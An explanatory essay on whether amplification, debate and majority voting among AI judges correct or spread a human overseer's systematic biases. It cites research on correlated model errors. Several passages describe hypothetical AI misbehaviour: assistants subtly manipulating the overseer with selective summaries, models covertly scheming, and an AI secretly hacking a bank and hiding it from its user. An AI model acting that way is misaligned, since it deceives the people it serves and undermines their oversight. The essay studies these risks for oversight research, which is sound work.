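# Does amplification correct or spread an overseer's systematic biases?

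## What amplification is and what kinds of error an overseer makes

Amplification is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on work that is too large or too difficult for an unaided person to judge. The person, called the overseer, splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants, and combines the answers. In many versions, developers then train a new model on the results and use it as the assistant for the next, harder batch of questions. The wider field is called scalable oversight or amplified oversight, and its aim, in the words of *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), is to "extend the reach of human judgement". But some mistakes in human judgment recur every time the same kind of question comes up, and amplification might correct those mistakes or spread them.

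Suppose an overseer, H, has two days to decide whether a new AI model is safe to release. H's evidence is a six-hundred-page safety report containing test results, transcripts, statistical appendices and arguments that connect them to a conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls this sort of document an "overall safety assessment". It estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Even with a free month, H would have to judge how far results from a small test model carry over to a large one, with no known correct answer to check against. The paper calls such jobs "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they lack clear criteria and people judge them badly in a systematic way. H also can't safely wait to see whether the verdict was right, since an over-optimistic one could put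 a dangerous model into use before anyone finds the mistake.

### One round of amplification and training

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described iterated amplification, which repeats the steps of delegating and training. They had in mind a case much like H's, identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H looks at small parts of the document as needed, never reading the whole, and asks questions that depend on less and less of the text, until a question depends on a single isolated fact.

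Call the current assistant A[n], where n counts the rounds of training so far. H cannot say whether the report supports a release, but H can write smaller questions. Which dangerous abilities did the developer test for? Do the figures in the summary match the appendices? How much weaker would the case be if the honesty tests turned out to be unreliable? A separate copy of A[n] answers each one, and H reads the answers and writes a verdict. H and the copies together make up the amplified system, Amplify(H, A[n]). The second step is distillation. The developers run the amplified system on many questions, collect its answers, and train a model to produce the same answers directly, with no H and no sub-questions. The result is the next assistant:

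A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the next round, Amplify(H, A[n+1]), H again chooses the sub-questions and weighs the replies, now with a better assistant. H's judgment therefore enters each round both through H's own coordination and through the assistant, which learned from that coordination in earlier rounds. H need not be present every time, as Hubinger notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues designed the procedure around a second model, H′, which learns from records of H's sub-questions and final answers and then replaces H when the system generates training data.

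At the start the assistant answers at random, so the amplified system is no better than H alone. The assistant first learns the simple answers that H can give without help. With those available, H can answer slightly harder questions, the assistant learns these too, and the process repeats. If H always asks k sub-questions and training loses no accuracy, A[n] imitates a team of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ copies of H. With ten sub-questions and four rounds, the team has 1,111 members. In real training, though, Christiano and colleagues found that the assistant was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating.

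The scheme resembles the training of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by searching ahead and then learning to predict the results of its own search. The rules of each game determined who won, so flawed play eventually led to losses. Iterated amplification has no outside scorer, and the standard for a good answer is implicit in how H chooses to combine the sub-answers.

If the rounds go on forever and training loses nothing, the limit is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers questions with access to a machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as that human would with access to the machine. This is equivalent to an unbounded tree of copies of one person, each able to delegate to further copies. Nobody can build it, but researchers use it as an ideal for real systems to approximate. The copies have to pass down easier questions than the ones they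 receive. If each copy just forwards its question, no work gets done, and the definition no longer determines a single behaviour. One behaviour that fits the definition might then be for every copy to give the same answer, because it is so persuasive that any copy who reads it repeats it.

Debate explores the same tree of questions with less work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems state answers to a question and take turns arguing before a human judge picks the winner. On the safety report, one debater might say that the model is safe, the other might point to a failed test on page 212, and the first might reply that the developer fixed the fault and repeated the test. The full set of possible arguments and replies is far too large to show anyone. A single debate follows one path through it, and if both debaters are strong and each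 has picked its best line, the outcome is evidence about the paths they left out. Irving and colleagues liken amplification to a definition of a class of problems in complexity theory by branching recursion, and debate to a definition of the same class by two-player games.

The first experiments on iterated amplification had no human overseer. Christiano and colleagues chose five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, and wrote an algorithm to act as H. The assistant learned nearly as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training took tens of millions of solved problems. A real person would have introduced "complications", according to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), and the researchers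 left those for later. An algorithm that always splits a problem correctly has no biases to pass on, so these experiments did not test what amplification does to H's errors. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

### Random, systematic and value-level errors

A random error varies independently from one judgment to the next. Suppose that late on the second afternoon, H misreads 0.3 percent in a table as 3 percent. Another copy of H, or H on another day, would very likely read it correctly. Over many judgments, such errors tend to average out.

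A systematic error, or bias, recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question. Bowkis and colleagues describe one that fits the safety report. Suppose H reads about ten experiments, each suggesting that the model is not scheming, and counts them as independent evidence, although all ten rest on one shared assumption about how such models work. Let H begin at even odds, and let each result be twice as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. Ten independent results would shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and leave a probability of scheming of about 0.1 percent. But if the results are perfectly correlated, they count as only one piece of evidence, which shifts the odds by a factor of two and leaves a probability of 33 percent. H would read every figure correctly and still underestimate the probability of scheming. H will probably make the same mistake on the next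 report, and other reviewers may too, since Bowkis and colleagues list biases that reviewers share as another source of correlated error.

A value-level error is a mistake in what H cares about or how H weighs it. Suppose H learns that the model gives dangerous advice to some users in a mental-health crisis. H understands how many people this affects but approves the release because the product is useful to everyone else. This is an error only if H would have refused after long thought. Otherwise, it is just a preference that other people dislike. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". By that definition, people can be wrong about their own values, which are determined by what they would say if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited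 time and their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are unsure that it is well defined for actual humans, and to the extent that it isn't, value-level error isn't well defined either.

H still has to make value judgments when assistants do the factual work. Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Assistants can estimate costs, delays and likely ridership, but someone still has to decide how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the assistant would learn these judgments from H along with everything else.

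Irving and Askell also list lack of knowledge and limited capacity for thought among the reasons people answer badly. These are better seen as causes of error than as further classes of it. An H who cannot follow a statistical appendix may guess, which produces a random error, or may trust the argument with the most equations, which produces a systematic one.

### When a false belief and a different value look alike

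The classes are easy to define and can be hard to tell apart. Consider a reviewer who always discounts rare harms. The developer puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000, and the reviewer waves it through, as with every rare harm before. Perhaps the reviewer believes that such accidents are ten times rarer than they are. Or perhaps the reviewer accepts the figure and gives accidents of this kind a tenth of the weight they would get on reflection. If L is the full weight of the harm, and the reviewer sets probability times weight against the benefits of release, the two explanations come to the same number:

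1/100,000 × L = 1/10,000 × L/10

Both kinds of reviewer would approve and reject the same reports. A third kind knows the frequency and cares about the harm but rounds small probabilities down to zero when deciding.

Economists have known a version of this problem for decades. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Her willingness to bet on his recovery therefore depends on both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would enjoy the winnings, so nobody can infer her belief from her bets without assuming something about her values.

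Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a broader result about machines that infer what people want from what they do. They divided a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's irrationality. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because an explanation with exactly the opposite reward function is about as simple as the sensible one. People face the same ambiguity when they interpret one another. In an experiment reported in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), participants explained an agent's choice of where to eat, and their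 leading explanations included both false beliefs and preferences.

Showing the reviewer the accident records can help tell a false belief from a different value, because only a false belief gives the reviewer reason to change the verdict. Tsakas offers a subtler method, which would work here as follows. A coin toss decides whether the model will run with an extra filter, and the reviewer does not see the result. The reviewer is asked how likely it is that the filter was off if an accident happens, and how likely if none does. Once the outcome is settled, the reviewer has nothing at stake in the filter, so values should not affect the answers. Bayes' rule combines the two answers with the known odds of the coin to give the accident rate the reviewer expects without the filter.

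When the harm is rare, the second question requires a more precise answer than almost anyone can give. A reviewer who expects accidents at a rate of 1 in 10,000 without the filter and 1 in 100,000 with it would have to answer 0.49998 instead of 0.5. A better-chosen side question would avoid that decimal, but the reviewer would still have to report some very small number accurately. The assistant in training is worse placed than any questioner to tell the two reviewers apart, because A[n+1] learns only from questions and final answers, which are the same for both.

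### Whether the amplified system is more capable, and whether its errors differ

Whether Amplify(H, A[n]) is more capable than H is a separate question from whether its errors differ from H's. Christiano and colleagues based their case on capability. They argued that if ten copies of the assistant do even 10 percent better together than one does alone, the amplified system still provides a useful training signal, and they pointed out that human organisations often outperform individuals by far more. On the safety report, assistants can cover all six hundred pages and notice that page 40 contradicts page 410. Bowkis and colleagues are more cautious. Some sub-questions will themselves be matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model bears on the real one. Splitting the task helps as long as these sub-questions are easier to judge correctly than the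 original question, and they regard it as open whether that is true for safety research.

Whether the errors differ has to be measured separately. Combining human and AI judgments can beat either alone only if some of their errors do not overlap, a condition that *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* takes from earlier research on human decision-making. A second reviewer who is no better than H but has different blind spots may therefore add more than a faster copy of H would. But different errors can also be harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents to make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Human reviewers may miss such mistakes because they are not used to looking for them.

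Suppose H alone judges a hundred reports for which someone else knows the right verdict, and gets forty wrong, ten of them by counting related experiments as separate evidence. The amplified system judges the same hundred and gets twelve wrong. Its accuracy is 88% whether those twelve include all ten of the old cases or are all new errors on reports that H judged correctly alone. In the first case, a bias that lay behind a quarter of H's errors now accounts for five-sixths of the remaining ones.

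## The argument that amplification multiplies an overseer's biases, and the replies

There is a simple argument that H's bias will survive however large the amplified system becomes. At every node of the tree, H or a model that imitates H answers a question. If H has a blind spot, every node has it too, including the nodes that check the others' work. Nothing outside the tree corrects the resulting error, so it remains in the final verdict.

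The H who treats ten experiments as independent, although they share one assumption, gives each experiment to a separate copy. Each copy reads its result correctly. H multiplies the replies, gets the same 1,024 to 1 as before, and asks an eleventh copy to check the working. The eleventh copy finds nothing wrong, because it would have multiplied them too.

Amplification can also make this error bigger. With more help, H finds ten further experiments in the appendices that share the same assumption. H's odds rise to 2²⁰, about a million to one, and H's estimate of the chance of scheming falls from 0.1 percent to 0.0001 percent, though the right figure is still 33 percent. A bias that depends on the amount of evidence grows as the system reads more. The argument implies only that other biases persist, such as a habit of favouring the first option on a list, because more evidence gives them no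 reason to grow.

The premises look stronger when the nodes are AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training may make AI researchers' outputs more correlated than human researchers' outputs. They also think existing oversight methods, including debate, lack a good way to combine correlated evidence, which is what H gets wrong here.

Better training would not remove the problem. Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal, treats amplification and debate as fast ways to evaluate a huge computation. He asks whether the slow version, which follows every branch, would be safe even with small disturbances, and whether training produces something close to it. A biased H can make the slow version unsafe, and training that closely matches it would then reproduce the unsafe result. His example of a bias, which also fits the safety report, is that people love to be optimistic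 about new safety schemes. Many organisations plan to use these methods on automated safety research.

### Armstrong: each round has only local criteria

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, who proved the theorem on inferring preferences with Mindermann, made a version of this argument about the whole sequence of assistants. He argued that developers don't know what a trustworthy final assistant looks like, so they can't compare each round with it and have to choose each step by "imperfect local criteria". He described the sequence as a random walk through possible minds and saw no reason to expect it to end somewhere good. He was worried about what happens between H and the assistants. He had no real objection to distillation, and considered whether it would work an empirical question.

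He pictured H as a king with all-seeing ministers. After many rounds the assistants know far more than H, who has to rely on them to summarise the evidence and predict the effects of each choice. Their wording can push H towards almost any decision. They can do this without colluding or lying, since true statements can mislead. If every assistant on the safety report puts the passed tests first and the failed ones in a subordinate clause, H reads fifty summaries that favour the same conclusion and mistakes them for independent opinions.

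H could produce that lean by accident. If H asks several assistants for a plan and stops them all as soon as one plan looks good, training on those records favours assistants that quickly write plans H likes. Armstrong thought a few more rounds could make the assistants extremely good at manipulating H, who would by then depend on them to notice the manipulation. Trying to weed out corrupted assistants might only favour those that appear uncorrupted. H might also steer later overseers on purpose, for instance to protect a religious or political belief that the assistants' findings threaten, and might sincerely think this is right.

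Not all of these stories depend on H's own bias spreading. In the ministers case, the assistants could pick up a bias anywhere in their training and pass it to H. Armstrong could also imagine Amplify(H, A[10]) working out what people value better than he or H could, and said he would have written a very different critique if amplification's supporters had presented it as a limited aid of that kind.

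### Yudkowsky: good parts do not guarantee a good whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to amplification even when H means well. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which an English speaker follows written rules for handling Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding them. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside cannot order the dish they want in Chinese. In the same way, thousands of decent people could each spend a day on a fragment of a calculation without knowing its purpose, and their decency would have no effect on the calculation.

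Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way to train neural networks using second derivatives. He imagined copies that each start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stop. He could not see how any number of them would invent the method unless they were blindly running some larger program. Christiano answered that systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures. He planned to build weak assistants free of those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He said he had never relied on good parts adding up to a good whole. He thought their underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided up, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

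Yudkowsky's point that good behavior at every node does not guarantee a good result also weakens the pessimistic argument, since bias at every node need not make the result equally biased. The effect depends on how the tree combines the answers. Suppose every copy of H overestimates lengths by 10 percent. If the tree calculates the ratio of two lengths, the errors cancel and the ratio is exactly right. If it adds lengths, the total is 10 percent too high, and if it multiplies three lengths to find the volume of a box, the result is 33 percent too high.

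He separately objected that amplification lacks outside correction. For example, a neural network that plays Go might choose somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Its trainers could build a second network that jumps straight to the state the first one reaches after a hundred steps, let it run on from there, and repeat the process. The training uses only the moves each network settles on, not who won, so if those moves stop improving at some level, every successor's will too. He argued that amplification works only to the extent that H could become very wise by thinking for longer.

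Christiano accepted that limit but did not find it a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers. Whether amplification corrects systematic errors depends largely on whether he is right. If H would drop a bias after a year of thought, amplification might remove it in an afternoon, but more copies of H won't remove a bias that H would keep forever.

### The complaint about bureaucracies

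Another objection is that a huge tree of people passing tasks to one another is a bureaucracy, and bureaucracies work badly. Defenders answer that all the nodes share one set of values, so there is no departmental rivalry. Critics reply that most people in real bureaucracies are already trying to help, and that the trouble comes from dividing the work. Good ways to split a problem are rare. Subordinates can hear the whole problem explained and still solve a slightly different one. If H cannot tell an expert from an impressive fraud, H cannot delegate that choice either, because H can't tell which copies would choose well.

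The independent researcher Wei Dai, who was sceptical about HCH, thought the critics were overconfident. He argued that economic theories of why firms and markets waste resources mostly assume that people have different interests, while copies of one person might share the same ones. The critics replied that people with the same interests can still lack information they need. For example, early in the Covid pandemic, the members of one shared house trusted each other to be honest but still spent hours every week negotiating rules about walks and takeaways. Most of the negotiation stopped after they began charging themselves a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

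Much of this complaint predicts confusion and waste more than any particular bias, but one part concerns bias directly. A copy of H deep in the tree might ignore its task and write back that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a gripping argument attached. Each copy above decides whether to pass the message on. In a vast tree even rare messages of this kind become numerous, and those that reach the top have been selected at each level for persuading H. If a misleading argument convinces one reader in ten, it would get past six unrelated readers once in a million times. But if all six are copies of H, and whatever convinces H once convinces H every time, it gets through once in ten.

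Defenders also argue that a developer who reuses one model at every node can work out a careful procedure for cooperation once and apply it everywhere. They add that a hundred rounds with two sub-questions each would approximate a team of about 2¹⁰⁰ copies, which is unlike any human organisation. Critics note that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and see no reason for the trend to reverse at enormous sizes. Because these trees are so different, experience with human organisations can't settle the question.

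### Different questions, more time and more checking

A copy of H may avoid H's mistake if it gets a different question. If asked what single error would make all ten experiments misleading, the copy has nothing to multiply, and it will probably look for a shared assumption and find one. A blind spot therefore need not appear at every node. More time helps for a similar reason. In an early description of HCH, Christiano gave the person a few days per question, so H could reconsider a snap judgment made late on the second afternoon.

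Someone choosing where to live in a hurry might pick a city that friends have praised. Many copies of that person could check the safety, prices and walkability of every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities, which would remove any bias that came from taking a shortcut. But if the person wrongly believes that old houses are always unsafe, every copy will mark down the old neighbourhoods. Someone also has to think of the useful question. An H who has never considered that experiments can share an assumption may not ask any copy to look for a shared assumption.

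The next reply is that the checkers need not fail along with everyone else. HCH is an idealised system with no resource limit, so it could spend more than 99 percent of its effort on checking. H could send the whole original question to many teams, have them try different approaches and criticise each other, and let any node ask the node above what a question meant. H could even be a hand-picked group of people with different strengths, which removes the premise that every node is the same person. Real systems would need extra resources for all this, although after distillation the extra might be only a fixed multiple of the human time.

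Critics respond that H has to know what to check. If an important question is missing, watching the tree at work won't reveal the gap, and copies asked to list the important questions face the same problem. Defenders reply that nobody needs the full list in advance, because they expect a careful team, given a few weeks and its own tree, to come up with most of the precautions that critics can think of. Both sides have a point, for different biases. A standing instruction to look for shared assumptions would deal with the ten experiments, because statisticians noticed that mistake long ago, but nobody can write such an instruction for a bias that hasn't been identified.

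Some trees could also run experiments to check their answers against outside evidence. A persuasive but false claim is less likely to spread if a node can test it quickly, and even a leading critic of the tree was much more hopeful about a version with access to a laboratory. H's main question about the safety report is poorly suited to this kind of test, since H cannot safely release the model to see whether it schemes.

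### Christiano's reply about corrigibility

Christiano's optimism rested largely on a different idea. He argued that the loop can distort H's values or opinions somewhat as long as it preserves corrigibility, by which he roughly meant the intention to help the user and keep the user in control. An assistant with a slightly distorted copy of H's preferences would normally build successors with the same distortion or a worse one, but a corrigible assistant tries to improve the copy because it knows that H would want that. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam, because the process turns back towards the right path after an error unless the error is large enough to destroy corrigibility.

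He also expected corrigibility to be easier to learn than values. An assistant needs only a rough model of people to predict that someone who presses the off button wants it to turn off, or that people don't want to be misled. An assistant that cooperates only because it shares H's long-term goals has much less room for error, since a slight difference in goals could make it H's opponent.

The reply is that the tree can be corrected from outside, because a person remains in a position to correct it. If H discounts rare accidents, a corrigible assistant would show H the accident records, since H would want to see them. The records can correct a false belief, but not an error in H's values. The overseer who trains the system also may not be its eventual user. Christiano usually pictured the overseer as an engineer at Google and the user as a visitor to Google's website, and he expected the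 engineer's imperfect motives to make the system imperfectly corrigible to the visitor.

### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai understood the appeal but suspected that closer study might show corrigibility to be as difficult to learn, and as sensitive to error, as values. It also depends on H teaching it. An H who is a religious fanatic and uses the training to promote the faith will not produce an assistant that keeps other people in control.

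Wei Dai's more detailed argument starts from translation. A fluent translator uses knowledge that they cannot put into words and can apply only by reading whole sentences. If H splits a sentence into tiny pieces, no copy can use that knowledge. Wei Dai thought that being helpful works similarly. He said that when he helps someone, he builds a picture of the person, works out what the request means, and balances the request against that person's morals and their control over events. He could not explain most of those steps well enough to divide them into pieces. A system that learned only from small pieces might take requests too literally and misread them without noticing. Larger pieces would carry more of the knowledge, but also more material that could corrupt H.

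He gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that the user would think this wrong. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence, but said the AI would have been incorrigible if it had hidden the hack so that the user could not object. He thought a competent system could probably avoid such a mistake, and that a system which made it could still recover. Wei Dai then said that he had seriously misunderstood the term, and Christiano admitted that he had no simple definition. The exchange clarified the scope of the reply by showing that an assistant can keep its good intentions and still be systematically wrong about what H wants.

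Christiano later became less sure that corrigibility was the right way to think about what happens inside the amplified system, where biases would spread, though he still found it a good way to think about how the finished system treats its users. Wei Dai returned to the subject years later and asked why a tree of people would be a good target for an AI to imitate, given that people are overconfident about almost everything, including ethics.

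### Testing the premises one at a time

Several of these disagreements are about things researchers could measure. They could ask one person or model the same questions with different wordings and different amounts of time, and see whether the errors occur on the same questions. To test whether checking works, they could write reports that count one assumption ten times, vary the share of effort devoted to checking, and count how many reports pass the check. To test the corrigibility reply, they could start with a slightly uncooperative assistant and see whether further rounds make it more or less cooperative. Each test needs questions with known answers, or at least an agreed measure of cooperation.

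Whether an error at every node must reach the top is partly a mathematical question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* gives a notation for it:

H : X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers, because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. M stands for the machinery around H, including the structure of the debate, when the machinery consults H, and how the judges learn. The claim to prove is that M(H) is safe, even when H is systematically wrong. M can only query H, so it has to take enough samples to account for random variation in the answers. But if H gives the same wrong answer every time, more samples won't reveal the error. M then needs another question that H answers correctly and that exposes the mistake, and whether one exists depends on the pattern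 of H's errors. For a value-level error, no one could tell whether M had found the right answer without also knowing what H would conclude on reflection.

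## What voting among copies removes and what it strengthens

The simplest way to use extra copies of an overseer is to ask several of them the same question and take the majority answer. Amplification seems to need a step like this. Suppose a verdict on the safety report depends on ten sub-answers, each with a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, and any bad one spoils the verdict. The verdict would then fail almost 10 percent of the time, and the failure rate could grow with every round of training.

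### Three agents and a vote

In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy he called reliability amplification. Three agents, drawn at random from the same source, talk for a while and each propose an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Christiano assumed that each agent is malicious with a small probability ε and is otherwise sound.

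The probability that at least two of the three agents are malicious is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03 percent if ε is 1 percent. Exactly one is malicious about 2.9 percent of the time, and then the result depends on the two sound agents. If they can't tell good proposals from bad ones and the choice is random, the overall failure rate stays at 1 percent. If the malicious proposal wins only one time in ten, the rate falls to about 0.32 percent. If it never wins, the rate falls to about 0.03 percent, so in the best case voting cuts the failure rate from ε to the order of ε².

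Engineers have long used the same method with unreliable hardware. In 1952 John von Neumann described circuits that run each calculation three times and take the majority result. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) explains that the part that takes the vote can also fail. If that part gives the wrong output at least one time in six, the majority is less reliable than the three results that went into it. The analysis assumes that the parts fail independently.

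A circuit has one correct output, but an overseer's question may have many good answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and 1 bad one, with each agent choosing among the hundred at random. Three agents will usually choose three different answers. If the sound agents cannot agree on a good answer, they may be unable to identify the bad one, and then voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1 percent. Sound agents therefore have to recognise one another's good answers. On a task with many steps, they also need a shared plan so that another agent can take over if the one whose first step won the vote later fails.

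The agents' abilities must be roughly balanced too. If each of three agents has a probability ε of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is almost 3ε. If a malicious agent were clever enough to persuade the other two every time, voting would nearly triple the failure rate. Arguing also leaves each agent less time to think about the question. Christiano hoped the gain in reliability would outweigh the loss in ability, and thought this plausible but not certain.

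### Questions that most copies get wrong

The classic argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a modern form, in which the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that its members judge independently and each is right more often than chance. Even if copies of H are right more often than chance on average, they may not be on particular questions.

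Suppose each copy of H answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time. A majority of 101 independent copies gets it right about 98 percent of the time. But on a harder question that each copy gets right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. If four-fifths of all questions are of the easier kind and one-fifth are of the harder kind, a single copy is right 56 percent of the time overall, and a vote of 101 copies raises this to about 79 percent. Adding more copies barely helps, because accuracy cannot exceed 80 percent.

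Voting improves answers overall but makes them worse on the harder questions. If two copies in five notice that the ten experiments in the safety report share an assumption, H has a fair chance of hearing about it by asking one copy, but almost no chance by taking the majority verdict of 101 copies.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in a comment on Christiano's proposal. He wrote that the scheme makes failure more likely on questions where an agent is already very likely to fail. He then realized that Christiano was addressing a different danger, that an agent's motives might go wrong regardless of the input, and had left inputs that reliably trigger failure to a separate proposal. Shah still wondered why bad motives would appear at random rather than in response to particular inputs.

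Language models produce much the same split between questions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked models to judge whether the work of AI agents met stated requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels. They ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, nine times on each of a sample of coding tasks. It was usually right on 80.2 percent of the items and usually wrong on the rest. On the items it usually got wrong, a single run was right 10.5 percent of the time, a majority of three 6.5 percent and a majority of seven 2.4 percent. A majority of nine was never right on these items because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to sort them. The model's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes and ended 3.6 points lower with nine. The five other models they tested on these tasks all gained from voting, mostly within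 the first three to five votes.

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it hurts most questions, because a few large gains can outweigh many losses. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent but lowered its chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered the chance on 65.7 percent. Agreement among the answers was a poor guide to which questions voting would help. Where Llama's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6 percent of the time.

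More time to think might help H drop a snap judgment, but it can also make the remaining mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models and measured how often two separately drawn wrong answers matched. Reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons. When wrong answers agree more often, they are less likely to split the vote and let the right answer win.

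### What averaging leaves behind

When judges give numbers instead of verdicts, the expected squared error of the average of n judges is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here b is the judges' shared bias, or how far too high or too low they are on average. The spread of each judge's errors around that bias is σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

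Only the term containing n shrinks as judges are added. It covers mistakes that judges make independently, such as misreading 0.3 percent as 3 percent. The ρ term covers mistakes that the judges share on a particular question, though the direction can change between questions. One misleading chart might push every judge's estimate up, and a chart in the next report might push every estimate down. The b² term covers error that goes in the same direction on every question, and adding judges does not reduce it.

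Suppose the judges estimate what percentage of dangerous requests the new model would refuse. They guess 10 points too high on average, the spread is 20 points, and the correlation is 0.25. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is about 22 points for one judge, 15 for ten judges, and 14 for a hundred or any larger number. If the judges kept the bias but erred independently around it, adding judges would bring the typical error down toward 10 points.

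The correlation also determines how many independent judges a panel is worth for averaging out noise:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.25, a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones, and no panel of any size is equivalent to more than 1/ρ. In tests that mix many kinds of question, a bias that affects only some kinds shows up as correlation, because all the judges who have it fail on the same items.

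### How often different models make the same mistakes

Copies of one overseer can be expected to share errors, and using models from different companies does not necessarily prevent this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong options. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

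Raw agreement is a misleading measure of similarity, because two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance and divided the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Their measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. This matters for oversight because models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67 percent of the answers from a more capable model in another family.

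*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such similarity weakens a panel. Nine models from seven families each answered a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A panel with that correlation, however large, could not be equivalent to more than 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

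Kohli took the majority view of a hundred people as the correct answer. A bias that most people share would therefore have counted as correct, so the test could not detect errors that H has in common with other reviewers.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, made from five freely downloadable models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was still right on 93 percent of a common set of comparisons, against 60 percent for the ten weaker judges, because the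 strong models made far fewer errors, even though they shared a larger fraction of them.

### How much a more varied panel helps

A different judge helps only if it is also accurate enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

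p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another family might cut the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2 percent. But if the new checker accepts 25 percent of false claims, the shared errors are 9.5 percent even at the lower correlation, only slightly better than with the original pair.

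Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 models from five families, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second way of reading the verdicts, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

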